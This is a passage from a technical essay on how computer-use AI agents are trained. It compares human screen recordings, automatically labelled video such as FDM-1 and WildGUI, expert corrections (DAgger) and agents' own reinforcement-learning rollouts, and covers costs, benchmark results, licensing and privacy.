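The inferior labels helped the weak agent a little and made the stronger one worse. This makes sense because, in the middle column, UI-TARS was learning from its own guesses, including the wrong ones. Automatic labels need to be more accurate than the agent's own guesses, which becomes harder as agents improve.

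In a separate test, Song and colleagues found that their labeller got the action and its details right 91.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for TongUI. The test favoured their labeller, because the test examples came from the same automated web browsing as its training data. No person recorded the 600,000 training examples, so a developer can train a useful labeller without human recordings.

Labelling the video automatically meant using a simpler set of actions. The labeller can output only a click, a release, a scroll, typed text, a wait or a pointer movement, so it can't represent Ctrl+C. Even if it could, it receives only two consecutive frames, which wouldn't be enough to detect copying.

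### FDM-1 and 11 million hours of video

In February 2026, Standard Intelligence, a six-person San Francisco startup, announced a much larger experiment. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, an agent trained on continuous screen video at 30 frames per second. The company trained a labeller on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings, used it to label 11 million hours of video, and trained FDM-1 on part of the labelled video.

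At $9 an hour, roughly the rate implied by AgentNet's annotation costs, 40,000 hours would cost $360,000. At the $100 an hour that Mercor offers office experts, they would cost $4 million. Recording all 11 million hours from scratch would cost about $100 million at the lower rate and $1.1 billion at the higher, which makes labelling existing video financially appealing.

#### Filling in the actions

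The labeller is a masked diffusion model. It receives all the frames of a clip, with a blank wherever an action could go. It estimates how likely each action is in each blank, fills in the answers it is most confident about, and repeats this with those answers in place, following a 16-step schedule. In the invoice example, it might label the click first and then the paste, which would make the earlier copy much easier to infer.

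Standard Intelligence also tried a more conventional labeller that used later frames, but it made a great many typos, probably because it made each guess separately even though neighbouring guesses depend on each other. If the video leaves it unclear whether someone pressed "t" in one frame or the next, separate guesses could put a "t" in both frames or in neither. A model that takes its earlier guesses into account can leave the second frame empty if it has already put a "t" in the first.

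#### Moving the mouse

Most of the agents described so far choose a position on the screen and jump to it. FDM-1 instead predicts how far the mouse moves in each frame, horizontally and vertically. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, the horizontal movement alone could take 3,839 values, from 1,919 pixels left to 1,919 pixels right.

Standard Intelligence divides each mouse movement by the screen's width or height, then sorts it into one of 49 bins in each direction. The bins are narrow for small movements and become exponentially wider for large ones. For example, movements of 2 and 10 pixels might fall into different bins, while movements of 400 and 420 pixels might share one. The lost precision matters little in a fast sweep, because the agent can correct its course in the next frame. With each movement, FDM-1 also predicts the position of the next click, which helps it follow an accurate path.

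#### Compressing the video

The company's video encoder, which turns frames into tokens, fits 1 hour and 40 minutes of video into a million tokens. That is about 5.6 tokens per frame, compared with roughly 1,500 for each of OpenCUA's screenshots. At that rate, the 600 frames of an average VideoCUA task would take about 3,300 tokens instead of 900,000.

The encoder learned by predicting hidden parts of its input. Standard Intelligence argues that encoders with a fixed amount of space per frame have to sacrifice either detail or compression, because a page of dense text contains much more information than a pointer crossing an empty desktop. In a test of copying text from the screen, its encoder learned about 100 times faster than a standard image encoder. An agent that works with accounts has to read every digit in a crowded spreadsheet correctly, which is harder than being accurate on average.

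#### What the tests found

The company compared agents trained on contractors' recordings, which had real logs, with agents trained on automatically labelled video. It ran 5,000 attempts per task at each stage of training.

Labelled video gave better results than contractors' recordings on target accuracy, symbolic memory and interface manipulation. On typing and verbal tasks, agents trained on labelled video kept improving, but more slowly than those trained on the recordings. Standard Intelligence attributes the slower improvement to labelling errors, which fits the low accuracy on key presses in VideoAgentTrek. Such errors do more harm in typing because one wrong letter spoils a password or a file name, while a slightly inaccurate mouse movement can still reach the button.

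The contractor results stop early because training had begun to repeat the same recordings. The comparison therefore shows that a large amount of labelled video can beat a much smaller amount of logged video at some tasks, but not that the two are equally useful per hour.

The company also published demonstrations in which FDM-1 shapes a gear in Blender and finds a bug in a mock banking app. With less than an hour of additional training data, FDM-1 steered a car around a block in San Francisco using the arrow keys. The gear video used virtual machines that can be copied mid-task, which lets an agent make many attempts from the same point. The video is evidence that FDM-1 can make the gear, but not of how reliably it can do so.

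### Larger open datasets since FDM-1

In May 2026, the open project *Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used more video than most of its predecessors. It started with the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos and narrowed them down to 4.16 million tutorials, about 300,000 hours. Google's Gemini 3 Pro labelled the actions in place of a specially trained inverse dynamics model. The resulting dataset, WildGUI, has 12.7 million trajectories.

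The labels appear to be good. In a manual check of 200 actions, more than 95% had accurate details. Five graders who weren't involved in the project rated the trajectories 4.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.05 for VideoAgentTrek's. Labelling cost about 7.6 cents per sample, or roughly $970,000 for the whole dataset if each trajectory counts as one sample.

WildGUI greatly improved grounding. After training on the videos and then on curated data, MiMo-VL-7B, an open model from Xiaomi, scored 56.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, up from 41.2%. The effect on whole desktop tasks was much smaller: the agent completed 12.3% of OSWorld, about seven more tasks than the 10.4% completed by an agent trained only on the curated data. The gain was larger on AndroidWorld, a set of live phone tasks, where the score rose from 23.3% to 31.9%.

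The curated data came mainly from phones and websites, which may explain why the desktop gain was so small. The agent also needed the curated data to perform well. Trained on the video alone, it completed 6.0% of AndroidWorld tasks, down from 16.4% before any of this training. Xiong and colleagues conclude that video provides broad knowledge of interfaces but that an agent still needs high-quality examples to follow complex instructions.

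The *T2T Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how much cleaning public tutorials need. Presenters often add arrows or coloured boxes to mark the right button, and a model can learn to follow these marks instead of reading the screen. The T2T pipeline rejects a video if boxes appear in at least a quarter of the sampled frames. It also searches backwards for a frame where the target is visible and the pointer isn't on it, much as OpenCUA does with its own recordings.

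After training on about 350,000 samples from this collection, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 50.3% to 57.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but only from 63.6% to 65.2% on AgentNetBench. Its accuracy on keyboard shortcuts fell from 26.7% to 16.7%, though the test has only 30 shortcuts. The developers left testing on live tasks to future work.

Another option is to train the agent itself to infer actions. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) trains an agent to predict the action between two screens (inverse dynamics) and the screen that follows an action, before training it on trajectories. Inverse dynamics is then meant to teach the agent how interfaces work, and doesn't have to produce labels for another model.

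### Is data still the constraint?

Standard Intelligence claims that its work on FDM-1 has ended the shortage of data and left computing power as the main limit on computer-use agents. This is reasonable in a narrow sense, because the company trained on only a portion of its video collection. Standard Intelligence's *How to Rack 30 Petabytes of Storage* describes a storage cluster with room for 90 million hours. In April 2026 the company raised $75 million, which it plans to spend on computing capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026).

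But plenty of video does not guarantee the right data. The company's results on typing suggest that accurate logs were still scarce, and it is considering a mixture of labelled video and contractors' recordings for larger models. Similarly, WildGUI used about 40 times as many hours of video as VideoAgentTrek and had better labels, but it added less than two points on OSWorld.

The tests of FDM-1 also give weak support to such a broad claim. Standard Intelligence designed and ran them itself, and hitting a target or typing a passage takes far less planning than reconciling two sets of accounts. The announcement gives no OSWorld score, so it offers no direct comparison with other agents. Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update* repeats the claim without adding results. Sequoia Capital's *Standard Intelligence* calls the results striking and the dataset the largest in the industry,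 but Sequoia led the investment, and rival laboratories don't publish the size of their datasets.

Public video is also limited to what people choose to publish. In VideoAgentTrek's collection, 36% of the videos were about operating systems, 16% were about office software and 7% were about workflows. Standard Intelligence lists film editing, coding livestreams and video games as examples of video that has accumulated online. An insurer has little reason to publish a video of someone handling a claim in its internal software, and good reasons not to. More game footage won't make up for the lack of such recordings.

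Tutorials also differ from ordinary work because the presenter usually knows the answer in advance, may cut out mistakes, and demonstrates features that many viewers want to learn. Livestreams are less polished and can include long stretches of real problem-solving, so they may be more useful for learning how people recover from errors. Neither normally comes with a written instruction or a check of the result. A shortage of data may no longer be the main constraint for common software and basic mouse control, but the evidence suggests that it is still a constraint for private, specialised work.

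### Permission to use public video

Publishing a tutorial doesn't automatically give others permission to train a model on it. Creators usually keep the copyright, although some choose a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse. YouTube's terms generally prohibit automated downloading without permission, and its setting that lets outside companies train on a creator's videos is off by default.

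Copyright law may still permit some training without the creator's consent. In the United States, this depends on whether the copying counts as fair use, which courts decide case by case. European Union law allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has properly reserved that right. Breaching YouTube's terms is legally separate from infringing copyright, so a developer could be liable for one and not the other.

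Developers reveal little about how they handle these issues. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues mention checks for licences and personal information but don't explain them. Standard Intelligence doesn't name the sources of its 11 million hours of video or the licences that cover them. A legal argument that covers private training may not cover open datasets that distribute screenshots from the videos, because these make new copies available to everyone.

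Privacy is a problem even when the creator agrees. A presenter demonstrating an email program may show messages from people who never expected to appear in a video or in training data. AgentNet has its annotators check each recording, but an automated pipeline that collects millions of videos would have to find such messages itself. Filters for cursors and coloured arrows aren't designed to do that.

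## Comparisons of human recordings with agents' own attempts

Demonstrations and tutorials mostly show the screens that a competent person reaches. An agent trained on them by behaviour cloning will eventually click the wrong thing and reach a screen that no demonstrator visited. It has had little training on such screens, so it is more likely to make another mistake. This is the main theoretical argument for having agents learn from their own attempts.

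### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a limit that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

Here *J* is the expected total cost of a task with *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the agent, π, chooses differently from the demonstrator, π\*, on the screens that the demonstrator reached. The agent's extra cost can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

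Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't repair any error. It completes a 50-step task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Every step from the first mistake onward is wasted, so an earlier mistake wastes more steps. On average, the agent wastes about one step of a 10-step task and 19 steps of a 50-step task. It wastes about 18 times as many steps on a task five times as long. The formula's upper limits for these two tasks are 2 and 50 wasted steps.

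Mistakes are easier to reverse in most office software, where a user can press Escape to close the wrong menu or undo the deletion of a row. If the agent repairs four out of five errors, only 0.4% of its steps do lasting damage, and it completes about 82% of the 50-step tasks. But it has to notice an error before it can repair it, which OpenCUA's agents often failed to do. Some errors also can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong customer.

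### Correcting the agent's own attempts

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer trains an agent on ordinary demonstrations and then lets it attempt some tasks. An expert looks at the states the agent reached, including the ones it reached by mistake, and gives the right action for each. The developer adds these answers to the original data, trains a new agent on the combined data, and repeats the process. In early rounds, the expert can take control for some steps so that a weak agent doesn't spend all its time in states it can't recover from.

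With enough rounds, the limit on the extra cost becomes roughly *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate on the states that the agents themselves reached and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs three extra steps to get back on course, the agent with 98% reliability wastes about three steps in a 50-step task instead of 19. If a mistake ruins the rest of the task even for an expert, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

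Later theory weakened the case against demonstrations. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic objective that developers of computer-use agents normally use. They proved that the agent's shortfall relative to the demonstrator need grow only in proportion to *T* if the demonstrator always does the same thing in a given state and a single model handles every step and can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. Under those conditions, an expert's corrections offer no general advantage without further assumptions.

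Recorded office work doesn't meet the conditions very well. Annotators may use either a menu or a shortcut for the same step, and an accountant may hold back an invoice because of a phone call that isn't in the recording. Foster and colleagues show that growth with the square of *T* can return when the demonstrator's choices vary. They also expect corrections to help in practice for reasons that the usual theory doesn't capture. Compounding errors are therefore a real risk for a cloned agent, but they don't necessarily grow with the square of *T*.

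DAgger is awkward to carry out with people because the experts would have to work out what the agent had already done and come back for each new round. The labelling itself would be affordable, even at Mercor's $100 an hour, since 1,000 attempts of 30 steps each, at ten seconds a step, would take about 83 hours. Bosworth's plan for Meta's agents to learn from the moments when employees intervene is a looser version of the same idea, in which people correct the agents during ordinary supervision.

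Researchers now usually replace the expert with a stronger model. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that fix software bugs in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. Their 8-billion-parameter agent solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, 3.6 percentage points more than with the next-best training method. These agents work with code and text, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents that operate software through screens.

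*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that step-by-step corrections are unreliable because many actions can be judged only later. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a stronger model instead takes over at a random point and finishes the task. A program can then check the result, but the method loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

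### Learning from rollouts

The simplest way for an agent to learn from practice is to copy its own successes. The agent attempts each task several times, a checker discards the failures, and the developer trains the agent on the rest, using the same objective as for human demonstrations. *PRO-CUA* (2026) calls this filtered behaviour cloning and describes it as the prevailing way to train computer-use agents, whether the trajectories come from people, stronger models or the agent itself. The agent gets practice on screens it reaches itself, but tasks it fails on every attempt provide no training examples.

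A stronger model can supply the missing successes. To train Microsoft's web agent *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) had language models invent tasks for real websites, which two cooperating agents then attempted. One agent planned and monitored progress while the other operated the browser. Three model-based checkers judged each attempt by its actions and answer, by a list of criteria, and by the screenshots. This produced 145,603 trajectories at about $1 each, without any human recordings.

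About 70% of the trajectories came from agents inventing tasks while exploring websites, and these averaged only five or six actions. Flight bookings averaged more than 20 actions, and only 3% of attempts passed the checks (11% with a more reliable browser service). Automatic collection therefore favours short, easy tasks, much as human collection does. Awadallah and colleagues also avoided tasks that required a login and stopped before any purchase, so the agent had no examples of the steps that follow. The follow-up, *Fara-1.5* (2026), uses six simulated websites where agents can practise actions such as sending an email or booking a flight.

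The checkers agreed with people 83.3% of the time. They wrongly passed 16.7% of failures and wrongly rejected 18.4% of successes, assuming the reported error rates are defined in the usual way. These errors matter most on difficult tasks, where few attempts succeed. If only 10 of 100 attempts succeeded, the checkers would pass about 8 successes and 15 failures.

Reinforcement learning also makes use of the failures. *Qwen-CUA*, which describes Alibaba's agent, is the most detailed account of this for a model near the top of the current rankings. Its developers built about 40,000 tasks in simulated websites and desktop programs, each with a prepared starting state and a program that scores the outcome. The agent attempts a task several times, and each attempt receives an advantage:

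$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \delta}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the attempt's score, *r̄* and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

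Demonstrations can help an agent succeed often enough to learn from its own attempts. The Qwen team keeps a task for reinforcement learning only if the agent succeeds in at least one of eight trials but not in all of them. An agent that succeeds 0.5% of the time has only a 4% chance of at least one success in eight trials. If demonstrations raise its success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 83%.

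Judging an attempt by its outcome also gives every action in it the same credit, so a failed attempt counts against its correct clicks. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses failures more precisely, comparing a failed attempt with a successful one to find the first step where the agent acted differently in an equivalent situation. Training then favours the successful action over the failed one. For the screen that follows the mistake, it favours stopping to reassess over carrying on, which gives the agent practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

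### Tests that start from the same model

He, Jin and Liu ran one of the few experiments that compare human and model trajectories with the base model held fixed. As He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, explain, two annotators recorded 312 tasks on Windows in a single day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning for each step. The researchers then showed Claude each state the annotators had reached and had it propose nine alternative actions, which nobody carried out. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on several versions of the data and tested it on 141 live Windows tasks:

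| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human trajectories | 17.2% |
| 3,120 rollouts by Claude on the same tasks | 26.2% |
| 312 human trajectories and 2,808 rollouts by Claude | 26.9% |
| 312 human trajectories, with nine alternatives from Claude at each step | 36.0% |

Claude itself completed 32.6%. The human-only run had about a tenth as many actions as the others, so its result is not a fair measure of human data. In the third and fourth rows, which are a better comparison, replacing a tenth of Claude's trajectories with human ones changed the score by 0.7 points, or one task.

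The last row is the most interesting because it used about the same amount of data as the two rows above it. Claude's suggestions were more useful when they started from states that people had reached than from states Claude reached on its own. All 3,120 of Claude's rollouts went into training, probably including many failures, and filtering those out might have narrowed the gap. Still, the best agent had learned only from screens on the annotators' paths, so for a model this weak, good suggestions along a correct path seem to have helped more than practice at recovering from mistakes.

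He and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better planning and found little improvement in knowledge of the software or in grounding. A 7-billion-parameter model given the same data rose only from 5.0% to 6.4%. The larger agent did worse with 50 steps than with 30, because it often kept working after finishing a task and spoiled the result.

A more recent comparison appears at first to show that human recordings do harm. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, trained the 7-billion-parameter agent UI-TARS-1.5 on AgentNet and, separately, on 93,000 trajectories from the Kimi-K2.5 model. Kimi invented each task, checked that the desktop contained what the task required, and then attempted it. These are the results on OSWorld:

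| Training data | Training updates | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 26.3% |
| AgentNet, recorded by people | About 750 | 8–10% |
| Kimi's trajectories | About 700 | 24.9–30.9% |
| Kimi's trajectories | About 4,800 | 45.0% |

The middle two rows are close to a matched comparison, and Kimi's trajectories clearly did better. The range for Kimi comes from different ways of choosing a subset of the trajectories. Choosing them to cover many combinations of applications worked best.

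But the datasets differ in their applications and operating systems as well as in who performed the tasks. Nearly half of the labelled Kimi trajectories use LibreOffice, which is prominent in OSWorld, and some of the desktops came from OSWorld's own setup files. Most of AgentNet comes from Windows and macOS, whereas Kimi worked on the same kind of Linux desktop as OSWorld. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture of applications is closer to OSWorld's than AgentNet's is.

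Switching UI-TARS to a new format may have caused much of the fall to 8–10%, since the agent scored only 11.7% early in training on Kimi's data. OpenCUA reached about 25% with a model of the same size by training on similar human recordings with its full recipe. The experiment shows that a developer can do better on OSWorld with a large, well-targeted synthetic dataset than by adding AgentNet to an existing agent, but it doesn't show that a human trajectory is less useful for training than a synthetic one of the same task.

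A robotics experiment came closer to isolating that question and got the opposite result. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) matched the model, training budget, number of demonstrations and source of starting positions. Robot arms trained on human demonstrations completed 97.7% of tasks, compared with 56.7% for those trained on synthetic ones. Guiding an arm is very different from clicking a button, so we can infer little about office software from the size of that gap. But the result shows why comparisons need to use the same number of demonstrations before anyone concludes that human data is inferior.

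Xue and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what practice adds after demonstrations. They started from an early version of OpenCUA-72B, which had already learned from people, and trained it on successful rollouts:

| Training examples from rollouts | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.6 points |
| 226,000 | 6.8 points |
| 1 million | 8.1 points |

The gain is substantial, but fifty times as much practice brought only about three times the improvement. Xue and colleagues' best agent started from a newer model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and rose from 41.0% to 56.7% on OSWorld-Verified. They list ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 at 53.1%. Their agent's introductory training used only about 1,000 trajectories, all generated by models. They found that heavier introductory training raised early scores but made the agent harder to improve afterwards. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes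 a similar combination of continually refreshed data and reinforcement learning over many steps.

Reinforcement learning can also add little when the earlier training was good. In the final round of training for Qwen-CUA, it raised the score on a set of held-out tasks from 73.4% to 77.0%. Before that stage, the model had already learned from human trajectories and from demonstrations by other models, which the team had refreshed over several rounds. The small final gain therefore doesn't measure everything that practice contributed. Feizi and colleagues suggest that their own gains in grounding were small for a similar reason, because strong initial training leaves fewer errors to correct. They don't claim that this applies to other models.

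All of these pipelines have some human influence, and "no human demonstrations" usually means that nobody made new ones. Xue and colleagues used OpenCUA to generate some of their introductory trajectories. Jung and colleagues gave Kimi sample instructions from AgentNet as a guide to style, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, had supplied recordings to OpenCUA. If a teacher model learned from people, its rollouts pass some of that knowledge to the student.

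### The cost of practice

Agents' rollouts are not always much cheaper than human recordings. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports 1,777 successful desktop trajectories at an average of $0.47 each, and Fara-7B's trajectories cost about $1 each. AgentNet's human recordings cost roughly $1.50 each, including the reasoning that Claude wrote. The saving is large only in comparison with recordings by specialists, which might cost $42 or more each at Mercor's rates.

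Running agents and training on their attempts can also be expensive. The Qwen team had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors for its simulated computers. Xue and colleagues used more than a million hours of accelerator time across more than a thousand experiments. At an assumed $2 an hour, a million hours would cost $2 million, enough to buy about 1.3 million human trajectories at AgentNet's rates. The flexibility of using agents' own attempts is a bigger advantage than the price. A developer can generate attempts on demand, aim them at the agent's current weaknesses, and repeat the process after each round of training.

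### What the laboratories disclose

Alibaba gives the fullest account of human recordings in a current model. *Qwen-CUA* describes the workflow recordings mentioned earlier and reports that the team also collected new human trajectories between rounds of training, not only at the start. But the paper doesn't give the number of recordings or include a test of the model trained without them, so the model's scores on OSWorld-Verified (86.2%, or 87.6% for a larger version) reflect the whole training mixture.

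OpenAI has disclosed less. Its January 2025 system card for Operator mentioned datasets in which human trainers demonstrated computer tasks. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that supervised learning came before reinforcement learning. OpenAI has described GPT-6 Astra's training only briefly, without specifying whether it used new recordings.

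Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 listed data from labelling services and paid contractors, but didn't specify whether this included recordings of computer use. These older documents show that earlier models were trained on human data, but not how much today's models depend on it.

Nvidia has disclosed that it trained a released model partly on synthetic trajectories. Jung and colleagues, most of whom work at the company, say that part of their dataset was used to train Nemotron 3 Nano Omni.

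### A starting point or a lasting source?

One view is that recordings mainly get an agent started, and that it then learns more from practice. An agent trained to copy people is unlikely to become better than them, but *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with a reliable reward can discover shorter routes than the demonstrators took. Practice also produces the agent's own mistakes, which no annotator would think to make on purpose. Xue and colleagues' preference for a light introduction fits this view, as does the wide use of rollouts in 2026.

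Developers may even be able to skip demonstrations. The robotics work that cites OpenAI trained a general model in simulation with reinforcement learning alone, then used it on a real robot. This worked because the model could already earn some reward. As general models improve, fewer software tasks will need a human example to start training.

The opposing view is that human recordings remain the best training data for specialist software and for tasks whose success a program cannot check. The Qwen team had tens of thousands of simulated computers and still paid people to record work in CAD tools and Blender. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) describes an agent that generates most of its own trajectories but, for difficult tasks, receives a reference solution from a person or a model.

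A program can measure whether a metal bracket in a CAD file has the right dimensions, but a beginner agent may never produce a correct one. A few recordings could get it to its first success, after which it could improve through practice. By contrast, an agent can easily write a letter to an unhappy client, but a program can't tell whether the letter would satisfy the client. More practice doesn't solve that, because the agent needs a standard for judging its attempts.

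*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) argues that reliable signals of completion are rare on real desktops. Developers can have another model judge the result, but *CUA-Gym* (2026) warns that such judgements add noise that destabilises training. *CUA-Gym* instead uses coding agents to write the task, the starting state and the checking program together. This increases the supply of checkable tasks, but a program still can't check the client's letter.

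Experts could help train agents by grading the agents' work instead of recording their own. An expert who can write a good letter can also grade ten letters by an agent, and grading may take less time than recording. For unfamiliar software, *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) describes generating practice tasks from the manual to reduce the number of demonstrations each application needs. A manual doesn't cover a company's unwritten rules, such as who must approve a refund, so this method is more promising for teaching an agent to use a program than for teaching it to do a job.

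Recordings can also help an agent without further training. The agent in *UI-Mate*, for example, can consult a recording of a related task while it works. For a program that only one company uses, collecting a handful of recordings for reference may be more practical than thousands for training.

The case for training agents on their own attempts is strongest where the software is common, the agent sometimes succeeds and a program can check the result. Human recordings plausibly help elsewhere, but the evidence comes more from what developers choose to buy than from experiments. A direct test would remove the human recordings of specialist software from a strong 2026 training pipeline, spend the same money on more agent attempts or expert grading, and measure the difference in performance on that software.

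### Avoiding the screen

Some tasks don't require an agent to use the screen. Many programs have an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets other software control them directly. To change the date format in the earlier spreadsheet example, an agent could run a short script instead of opening menus, which would avoid the risk of clicking the wrong one.

Current agents aren't yet good at deciding when to do this. The Qwen team tested two models on MyPCBench, a set of tasks based on one user's files, accounts and history, with and without Bash, a tool for typing commands to the operating system:

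| Model | Average turns, screen only | With Bash | Score, screen only | With Bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 | 69.3 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen-CUA | 63.6 | 49.1 | 58.7 | 55.1 |

Both models used about 23% fewer turns but scored lower. The team blames poorly timed switches between screen actions and code, and expects training to fix this. An agent that can also write code has the top score on OSWorld-Verified, which suggests that combining the two methods can work well. *RecreationWorld* (2026) offers environments where agents can practise doing so.

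Ordinary recordings are a poor source for learning when to switch from menus to a script, because most office workers use the menus even when a script would be quicker. A recording can still show the agent what result the person wanted, but copying the clicks would teach it the slower method.

Direct interfaces won't replace the screen everywhere. An old claims system may not have an API, a supplier's website may offer one only to large customers, and an employer may not want an agent running commands on its servers. Some tasks are also visual, such as checking whether a label covers part of a chart. If agents increasingly use code for other tasks, recordings of routine clicking in popular software will lose value faster than recordings of closed, specialist programs.
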